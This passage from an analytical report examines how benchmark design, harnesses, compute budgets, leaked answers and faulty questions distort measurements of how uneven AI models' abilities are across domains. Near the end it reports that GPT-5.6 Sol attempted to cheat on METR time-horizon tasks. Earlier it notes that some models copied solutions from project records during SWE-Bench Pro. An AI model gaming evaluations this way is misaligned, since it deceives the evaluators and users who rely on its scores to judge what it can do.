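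AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth as well after AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. AISI normally sets this limit at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks into which models divide text) to make results comparable over time. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that results under the limit understate what the models can do.

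The best solve rate on Cybench, another cybersecurity test, also rose, from 15% in 2024 to 93%, even though Stanford HAI describes the test as having a very high ceiling because its 40 tasks took people between two minutes and almost 25 hours.

The same ceiling effect would apply to a profile built from time horizons. It would give only a minimum for the strong domains but a measured value for the weak ones, so the true spread could exceed the measured one by any amount. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when judged on the overall quality of the work. Models would probably take longer to reach the ceiling of a suite of messy tasks, and such a suite would also measure a weakness that the present ones leave out.

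### When models reached human scores

Stanford HAI's report compares the best score each year with a human baseline. Crossing dates, when any model is first known to have exceeded the baseline, are easy to understand and go back further than most other evidence. The table combines the report's figures with results from earlier sections. Where no crossing is known, "not by" gives the date of the last score, since a model may have exceeded the baseline afterwards.

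| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline | Best score | Human level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ordinary online workers | 2020 | 34.5% | 93% | 2020 |
| MMLU, experts | 2020 | 89.8% (estimate) | 93% | By June 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 2023 | 81.2% | 93% | Late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 2019 | 64.2% | 75% | By November 2025 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 2024 | 72.4% | 66.3%, or 75.0% on a revised version | Early 2026, unconfirmed |
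| MMMU (college questions with images) | 2023 | 88.6% | 88.2% | Not by February 2026 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 2023 | 78.2% | 74.3% | Not by early 2026 |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 2024 | 92% | 74.5% | Not by September 2025 |
| Video-MMMU (learning from videos) | 2025 | 74.4% | 66% | Not by the end of 2025 |
| ClockBench (analog clocks) | 2025 | 90.7% | 50.6% | Not by March 2026 |

The highest ARC-AGI-1 score cited here is Gemini 3 Pro's, from the example in Morris and colleagues, and later models may have done better. The two later puzzle sets in the series don't give a clear date for human-level scores. Stanford HAI gives no human baseline for ARC-AGI-2, on which Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, whether the newest models have a full score depends on the harness.

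The MMLU rows show that the date when models reach human-level scores depends heavily on which people they are compared with. GPT-3 was already ahead of ordinary online workers in 2020, but models took almost four more years to match the estimated score for experts. The MMMU baseline is the best human expert, and the top model is 0.4 points below it. Models would have matched an average expert earlier.

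A small gap can also be due to chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 88% has a standard error of about one point, so a gap of 0.4 points is hardly different from a tie. Among these results, the only report of a model passing the human score on OSWorld comes from the software vendor Arahi AI. It writes that GPT-5.4 "reportedly" scored 75.0% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, and notes that independent confirmation would be needed. That score is 2.6 points above the human one, with a standard error of about 2.3 points on 369 tasks.

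Luck matters more when the date of a human-level score is set by the first of many models to exceed the human baseline. Suppose five models each have a true success rate on OSWorld one percentage point below people's. Each has about a one in three chance of scoring above the human baseline in a single run, so if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is almost 90%. A benchmark that many developers report on will therefore tend to have an earlier date for its first human-level score than an equally difficult one that few of them use.

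Crossing dates also don't show how far models are from the human score before or after the crossing. ClockBench and MMMU both count as "not yet", though the best model is 40 points short on the first and less than one point short on the second. Models can also come close to people's scores and still differ greatly from people in other ways. The top score on Video-MMMU is about eight points below people's, but human experts improved by 33.1 points after watching the videos, compared with 15.6 for GPT-4o, the model that improved most. About a third of the models did worse after watching.

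### Benchmarks that models have not yet matched

Leaving out the benchmarks that have no date for a human-level score would remove the domains in which models are weakest. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, meaning that the event had not happened when observation stopped, so its date is known only to be later. *Too much information* (2022), a study of programs that solve logical formulas, has the same problem with runs that the researchers stop early, and uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each case for as long as it was observed.

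Here are five invented benchmarks, all last checked in December 2026.

| Benchmark | Released | Human level reached | Months from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | January 2024 | 12 |
| B | January 2024 | September 2025 | 20 |
| C | January 2022 | July 2024 | 30 |
| D | September 2025 | Not yet | More than 15 |
| E | August 2023 | Not yet | More than 40 |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate works through the crossings in order.

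1. At 12 months, all five benchmarks are under observation and one is crossed. The share still uncrossed is 4/5, or 80%.

2. At 15 months, D leaves the calculation, because nobody knows what happens to it after that.

3. At 20 months, three benchmarks remain and one is crossed. The share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.

4. At 30 months, two remain and one is crossed. The share falls to 53% × 1/2, or 27%.

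The median time to human level is 30 months, the point at which the share drops below half. The median would be 20 months if D and E were dropped, or if they were treated as if models had matched people on both in December 2026.

Leaving out D and E also understates the spread. The three known times have a standard deviation of 7.4 months. The standard deviation of all five will be at least 9.4 months, whenever models match people on D and E, and it has no upper limit until they have done so on both.

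The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that a benchmark's difficulty is unrelated to how long it has been observed, which is doubtful here. Researchers design new tests around what current models can't do, so the tests with the least observation time may also be the hardest. Developers also stop reporting results on old tests, which can leave a benchmark marked "not yet" long after models could match people on it. GAIA's last reading, from September 2025, predates several model generations.

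Newer tests have had less time to become saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant trend with age alone, but age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a statistical model that included several features. Counting only the saturated tests in each domain would therefore exaggerate the difference between knowledge and vision if the knowledge tests were old and the vision tests were new.

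The calendar date of a crossing is more useful for measuring the spread of abilities than the time since the benchmark's release, which partly reflects how well its creators guessed what would be hard. Calendar dates are also simpler to use in this example because all five benchmarks were last checked on the same date. The middle crossing date is September 2025, regardless of whether or when D and E are crossed. The first and last dates are 20 months apart among the three crossed benchmarks and at least 35 months apart among all five.

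### The records belong to different models

The dates when AI first reached human-level scores reflect the best model in each domain at the time, so together they don't describe the abilities of any single model. In Stanford HAI's figures, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to beat human experts on GPQA Diamond, while Claude Opus 4.5 led on OSWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMMU, GPT-5.4 on ClockBench and Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2.

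Scores for the same model on two tests are closer to the data needed to measure spread. Stanford HAI puts scores on a common scale by dividing them by the human baseline. The next table shows individual models' scores on MMMU and ClockBench, scaled in this way. Some models may have had slightly different settings on the two tests.

| Model | MMMU | ClockBench | MMMU, % of human | ClockBench, % of human | Gap |
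|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.3 | 18.9 | 92 | 21 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5 | 28.9 | 99 | 32 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2 | 32.2 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| GPT-5 | 81.5 | 11.1 | 92 | 12 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7 | 15.0 | 98 | 17 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9 | 8.9 | 95 | 10 | 85 |

The gap narrowed by 7 points across three versions of Gemini and barely changed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The best scores on the two tests, which come from different models, are 100 and 56, a gap of 44 points. Every model in the table has a wider gap than that. Claude Opus 4.6's gap is almost twice as wide, even though in March 2026 it led the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

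A single release can change the result. GPT-5.4 scored 50.6% on ClockBench, more than three times GPT-5.2's score. If the two models scored about the same on MMMU, the gap between GPT-5.4's MMMU and ClockBench scores was about 42 points, about half of GPT-5.2's gap. Two tests are far too few to represent a model's range of abilities, and ClockBench tests a narrow skill that a developer could improve without making the model better at vision in general.

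Dividing by the human baseline also limits how far ahead a model can appear. People score 92% on GAIA, so no model can exceed 109% of the human level there, while on OSWorld the maximum is 138%. A model with perfect scores on both would still seem uneven. Comparing the dates when models reach the human baseline avoids this problem, because reaching it is the same event on every test, but the dates don't show how far above the baseline a model scores.

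### Converting a lag into ability

Multiplying the time between the dates when models reached human level in two domains by the pace of progress gives a difference in ability. On the Epoch index, the best models have gained about 15 points a year since 2024. If they reached human level in mathematics 18 months before vision, their score rose by about 22 points in between. People at the baseline are at human level in both domains, so the 22 points measure how much harder it is for models to reach human level in vision than in mathematics.

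If time horizons double every 4.2 months, they grow by a factor of about 20 in 18 months (4.3 doublings). Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 index points corresponded to one doubling gives a similar factor, about 21, for 22 points. This agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates aren't independent because both series track largely the same models. With the older doubling time of seven months, the factor would be only 6.

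In the table of real benchmarks, the best models beat the experts on GPQA Diamond in late 2024 but had not matched people on ClockBench by the last reading, in March 2026. The lag is so far at least 15 months, or at least about 19 index points.

The conversion depends on several assumptions:

- The frontier rose at a steady rate throughout the lag. A burst of progress in the middle would make the true difference larger.
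- The human baselines are equally demanding. MMLU shows what happens when they aren't: the two baselines produce a lag of almost four years within a single test, where there can be no difference between domains.
- The weaker domain caught up because models became more capable in general. The jump on ClockBench between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may instead reflect work aimed at that kind of task, in which case index points say little about how far behind it was.
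- The dates for the best models also apply to the model whose profile is being measured. A developer whose models trail in vision will have a longer lag than the frontier.
- Equal numbers of index points represent equal amounts of ability, which Lewis disputes.

Even if all of these hold, one lag cannot show a trend. Two crossings give only one measurement of spread, so a researcher would need a series of measurements, for example from the dates on which models passed the average person, the average professional and the best expert in each domain.

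A series of lags measured in months could still mislead, because lags get shorter when progress speeds up. Suppose a model's horizon is always 60 times as long in one domain as in another, which is a gap of 5.9 doublings. If the doubling time fell from seven months to 4.2, the lag would fall from 41 months to 25, and the weaker domain would seem to be catching up although the ratio had not changed. Lags from different periods therefore need to be converted into index points or doublings, each at its own period's rate, before they are compared.

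## Unequal effort and leaked test questions as sources of error

A model's test score can be too low because the testers did not get its best performance, or too high because the test questions or their answers were in its training data. Researchers call getting a model's best performance elicitation, which includes the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and any extra tuning. They call the presence of test material in the training data contamination. Both problems affect some domains more than others, so they can change the spread of a model's scores across domains as well as their overall level.

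### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The best-documented example is GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, called the Provider Adapter. The standard deviation of two scores is half the gap between them, so the model's spread across mathematics and puzzles is 17.5 points with the standard harness and 1.2 with the Provider Adapter. The stronger domain also changes, from mathematics by 34.9 points with the standard harness to puzzles by 2.3 with the Provider Adapter.

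The harnesses differ in what the model retains between requests. According to ARC Prize, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes when it uses the standard harness. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098, so higher spending does not explain the higher score. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

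The effort setting mattered much more with the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort. For mathematics, OpenAI reports the model's best score across all effort levels. Comparing that with the low-effort puzzle score would give a spread of about 40 points, largely because the model ran at higher effort for mathematics than for the puzzles.

ARC Prize now labels the two conditions separately. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed. Scores from either can go into a profile if the other domains are tested under a similar condition.

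The two percentages also measure different things, since FrontierMath counts the problems a model solves and ARC-AGI-3 scores how few actions the model needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an estimated score of 48% for the average human tester. Even Astra's 62.7% may therefore not be a weakness relative to people, although the human estimate is for the public puzzles and Astra's scores are for a semi-private set.

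Harnesses can distort a trend as well. The same OpenAI post reports that the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public puzzles when OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out developers' own settings to keep comparisons fair.

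At Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores came from different harnesses. The next table shows how the harness affects the spread between Sol's 83.0% on FrontierMath and its ARC-AGI-3 score.

| Harness for ARC-AGI-3 | Spread, GPT-5.6 Sol | Spread, GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
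| Standard for both | 37.6 | 17.5 | −20.1 |
| Standard for Sol, Provider Adapter for Astra | 37.6 | 1.2 | −36.4 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction for both | 22.4 | 1.2 | −21.2 |

The last row is approximate because Sol's score is for the public puzzles, on which it scored higher. If its semi-private score had also nearly tripled, to about 22%, its spread would have been about 30 points and the fall about 29. The spread between these two tests therefore fell in every comparison, but the mismatched comparison in the last row overstates the fall.

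### Extra computing budget helps in some domains only

Inference compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer, and testers usually limit it by setting a maximum number of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised that limit far beyond the usual level. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same harness and budgets. Each model made ten independent attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. On most of the benchmarks, one right answer was enough. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right.

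| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

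A profile measured with the usual budgets would therefore understate these models' scores by about 12 points in mathematics and expert knowledge, and by almost nothing in medicine. The usual budgets for software were already large, so the small gains there don't show that computing matters little. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it rests on only 12 problems, which makes a gain of 11.7 points less than one and a half problems. The gain also varied widely between models.

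The rules for submitting answers also affected some tests more than others. Allowing more than one submission raised scores by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they were not.

McFadyen and colleagues then compared model generations on the five benchmarks above and on a set of 71 cybersecurity tasks that another group of models had attempted. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks, with the largest increases on FrontierMath and the cybersecurity tasks and the smallest on SWE-Bench Pro. Difficulty was measured by how often these same models solved a task. The gains were larger on harder tasks in FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity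 set, but not in Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently, except on HealthBench.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of their successors. A small budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's. Suppose an older model scores 30 in mathematics with a small budget and 35 with a large one, while its successor scores 40 and 60. If both models score 70 in medicine with either budget, the spread falls by 5 points with the small budget (from 20 to 15) and by 12.5 with the large one (from 17.5 to 5). If both score 20 in medicine instead, the spread rises by those same amounts, so the small budget hides part of the widening.

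### Whether older models received equal effort

The oldest model in the study by McFadyen and colleagues dates from April 2025, so the study provides no direct evidence about GPT-3 or GPT-4. GPT-3 could not have used such a budget, because it could take in only 2,048 tokens at once and had no training in using tools or summarising its own work. Brown and colleagues typically showed it some worked examples and took its immediate answer.

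GPT-3 also lacked post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and practise particular kinds of task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied what this stage adds, using thousands of models with openly available weights. For each benchmark, they estimated a capability boundary, the score exceeded by only about 2% of models with a given amount of initial training computation. Models without post-training scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far below it on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

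If GPT-3 followed this pattern, post-training could have raised its mathematics scores more than its knowledge scores. Most of its weakest MMLU subjects involved calculation, so its published spread is probably wider than it would have been with today's methods, though nobody knows by how much. One could object that post-training would have given GPT-3 a new ability instead of revealing one it already had, and the line between the two is often unclear.

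Testers can apply unequal effort even when they correct a test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI corrected a faulty problem in January 2026 and reran it only for models that had scored above 10%. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Weaker models had no chance to gain the point, which was worth about 2% of the total. Limiting the reruns saves money and the effect here is small, but repeated corrections of this kind would favour models that were already strong.

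### Leaked answers and targeted practice

A leaked answer raises a model's score without making it better at anything else. Targeted practice, such as training on thousands of competition problems, may give it a real ability, though perhaps a narrower one than the name of the domain suggests. New questions of the same kind and difficulty can distinguish the two, because only the gain from practice carries over to them. If that gain also carries over to other tests in the domain, it belongs in the profile, even if it makes the model more uneven.

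*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, an early check for leaked questions. It contains about a thousand new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular public set, in style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of relying on leaked answers.

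*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks before testing it. The advantage of newer models over older ones trained with similar amounts of computing power then largely disappeared. Some apparent progress between generations can therefore come from unequal preparation for the kind of test used.

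On four of Zhang and colleagues' six benchmarks, a boundary fitted to earlier models also described later ones well, but in mathematics the boundary kept rising. Between the start and end of the data, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The spread between the two grew from 6 points to 21, and the stronger domain switched from knowledge to mathematics. The boundaries suggest that training methods have considerably changed small models' strengths, although they don't describe any single model.

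Zhang and colleagues compared two tests to check whether leaked answers explain high mathematics scores. All the models they used came out after MATH-500, so its questions could have been in any model's training data, but the AIME 2025 questions could only have been in the training data of models released after 6 February 2025. If the AIME questions had leaked, these later models should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, there was a shift in that direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This result doesn't rule out a modest leak. Even a clear shift would not have proved a leak, since extra training on competition problems could have the same effect.

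A single model can score far above similar ones. A variant of Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on the hardest level of MATH and 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The next-best scores among models built on the same base were 8% and 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a genuine improvement, while an isolated jump may come from a leak or from tuning to the test. This is one reason they estimate a high percentile instead of using the record score. Such outliers would especially distort a profile built from the record score in each domain.

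In cybersecurity, scores fell sharply on newer questions. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. Because models might have learned about old flaws in training, OpenAI built a version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. If Astra's profile contained only cybersecurity and FrontierMath, switching to the newer version would raise the spread from 1.2 points to 29.3. The drop can't be attributed to contamination alone, because the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. GSM1k avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of the old and new questions.

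### Faulty questions and the SWE-bench audits

Grading that rejects right answers lowers the highest score a model can fairly achieve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found both this problem and contamination in the benchmark. Each of its 500 tasks asks a model to fix a real fault in open-source software, and hidden tests decide whether the fix works. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), most of which had tests that required details or extra features that the task description didn't mention.

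The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, so it overstates the rate for the whole set. Still, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If no model could fairly pass any of them, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, but Kaliaperumal's review lists a score of 97% for July 2026. OpenAI calls the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might pass some by clever guessing, but a score so far above 83.6% is a warning sign that test questions leaked.

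OpenAI found evidence that models had learned some answers in training. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software's developers had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks.

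Faulty tests and leaks can reinforce each other. A model that has memorized the original fixes can pass flawed tasks that a model that has never seen them fails. The gap between the two models is then wider than it would be on sound tasks, and the first model's coding score is too high compared with its scores in other domains.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented the benchmark as resistant to contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Engineers had judged 249 of the tasks (34.1%) broken, and a separate automated review with a final human check had put the number at 200 (27.4%).

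Some of these faults can raise scores, because the tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and in 4.1% according to the automated review. Subtracting these leaves 24.7% and 23.3% of all tasks, respectively, with faults that mostly penalise right answers. If models could not fairly pass any of those tasks, the highest fair score would be about 75–77%, again below the best reported score.

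Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Removing the tasks from a model's training data doesn't prevent this, because the copying can happen during the test.

Mathematics tests have similar faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If the errors had caused right answers to all 19 to be marked wrong, the highest possible score on the old version would have been 62%. Comparing one model's score on the old version with another's on the new one could therefore show a large gain that comes partly from the corrections.

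### Which way each error moves the spread

The same error can widen or narrow the measured spread, depending on which domain it affects. In this invented example, a model's true scores are 80 in its strong domain and 50 in its weak one, so the true spread is 15 points. The table shows the spread that testers would measure.

| Error | In the strong domain only | In the weak domain only | In both |
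|---|---|---|---|
| Poor elicitation costs 20 points | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Answers to 20% of questions leaked | 17 | 10 | 12 |
| 20% of questions reject right answers | 7 | 20 | 12 |

A model's profile looks too even when both domains have the same share of leaked or faulty questions. Leaks raise the weak domain's score more because the model would otherwise have got more of the leaked questions wrong. If a share q of the answers leaks, a true score of s becomes q + (1 − q)s, so a 20% leak turns 80% into 84% and 50% into 60%. Faulty questions lower the strong domain's score more because it has more correct answers to lose. If a share f of the questions is faulty, s becomes (1 − f)s, so a 20% share turns 80% into 64% and 50% into 40%.

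With more than two domains, a small error δ in one score changes the standard deviation by about

δ × (s − m) / (N × SD)

where s is the domain's score, m is the average, N is the number of domains and SD is the standard deviation. Overstating a score above the average widens the profile, overstating one below it narrows the profile, and an error in a score near the average hardly matters. In GPT-5's ten-domain profile, for example, lowering mathematics from 100 to 90 would reduce the standard deviation from 31.3 to 30.1. Raising memory storage from 0 to 10 would reduce it to 29.6. A large error can also reverse the order of two domains, as the choice of harness did for Astra.

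There is little reason to expect these errors to add the same amount to the spread of both generations, and so cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, because old tests have had more time to leak and developers keep improving their harnesses. The errors also work in opposite directions, so no single correction can fix the whole series. Leaked coding tasks probably make recent models look more uneven because coding is one of their strengths, while faulty coding tasks make them look more even. GPT-3's lack of post-training probably makes the earliest profile look too uneven.

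### Testing with equal effort and reporting bounds

Giving a model the same number of tokens in every domain may not equalize effort, because a budget that is generous in one domain can be tight in another. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, all six models stopped improving on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens, while all ten models tested on the cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million. A better approach is to increase the budget in each domain until the score levels off. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, to get the gain per tenfold increase. They regard growth as weak when this is below one point. A model that went from 60% to 61% in the last doubling would be gaining 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so its score would still understate its ability. They recommend publishing the whole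 curve of score against budget and comparing generations over the same range of budgets.

Fresh questions reduce leaks, particularly if testers write them from scratch and keep them private, but testers also have to run the older models on them. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, charts progress since GPT-4o using one testing framework. That removes one source of inconsistency, though the faults in SWE-Bench Pro remain. Running an older model with both its original harness and a modern one would show how much of an apparent improvement comes from the harness.

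When doubts remain about a result, testers can report a range. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on some of METR's time-horizon tasks, and METR (2026) reported its time horizon under three scoring rules. The horizon was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considers the measurement especially uncertain.

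The same can be done for spread. If each domain has a lowest and a highest plausible score, the standard deviation is largest when every score is at one end or the other of its range, so a researcher can find the maximum by trying all the combinations. It is smallest when the scores are as close together as their ranges allow. For FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, the figures above give a spread of 22.4 to 37.6 points for Sol and 1.2 to 17.5 for Astra. These ranges don't overlap, so the spread fell by between 4.9 and 36.4 points. Using the same kind of harness for both models narrows the estimate to roughly 20 to 29 points.
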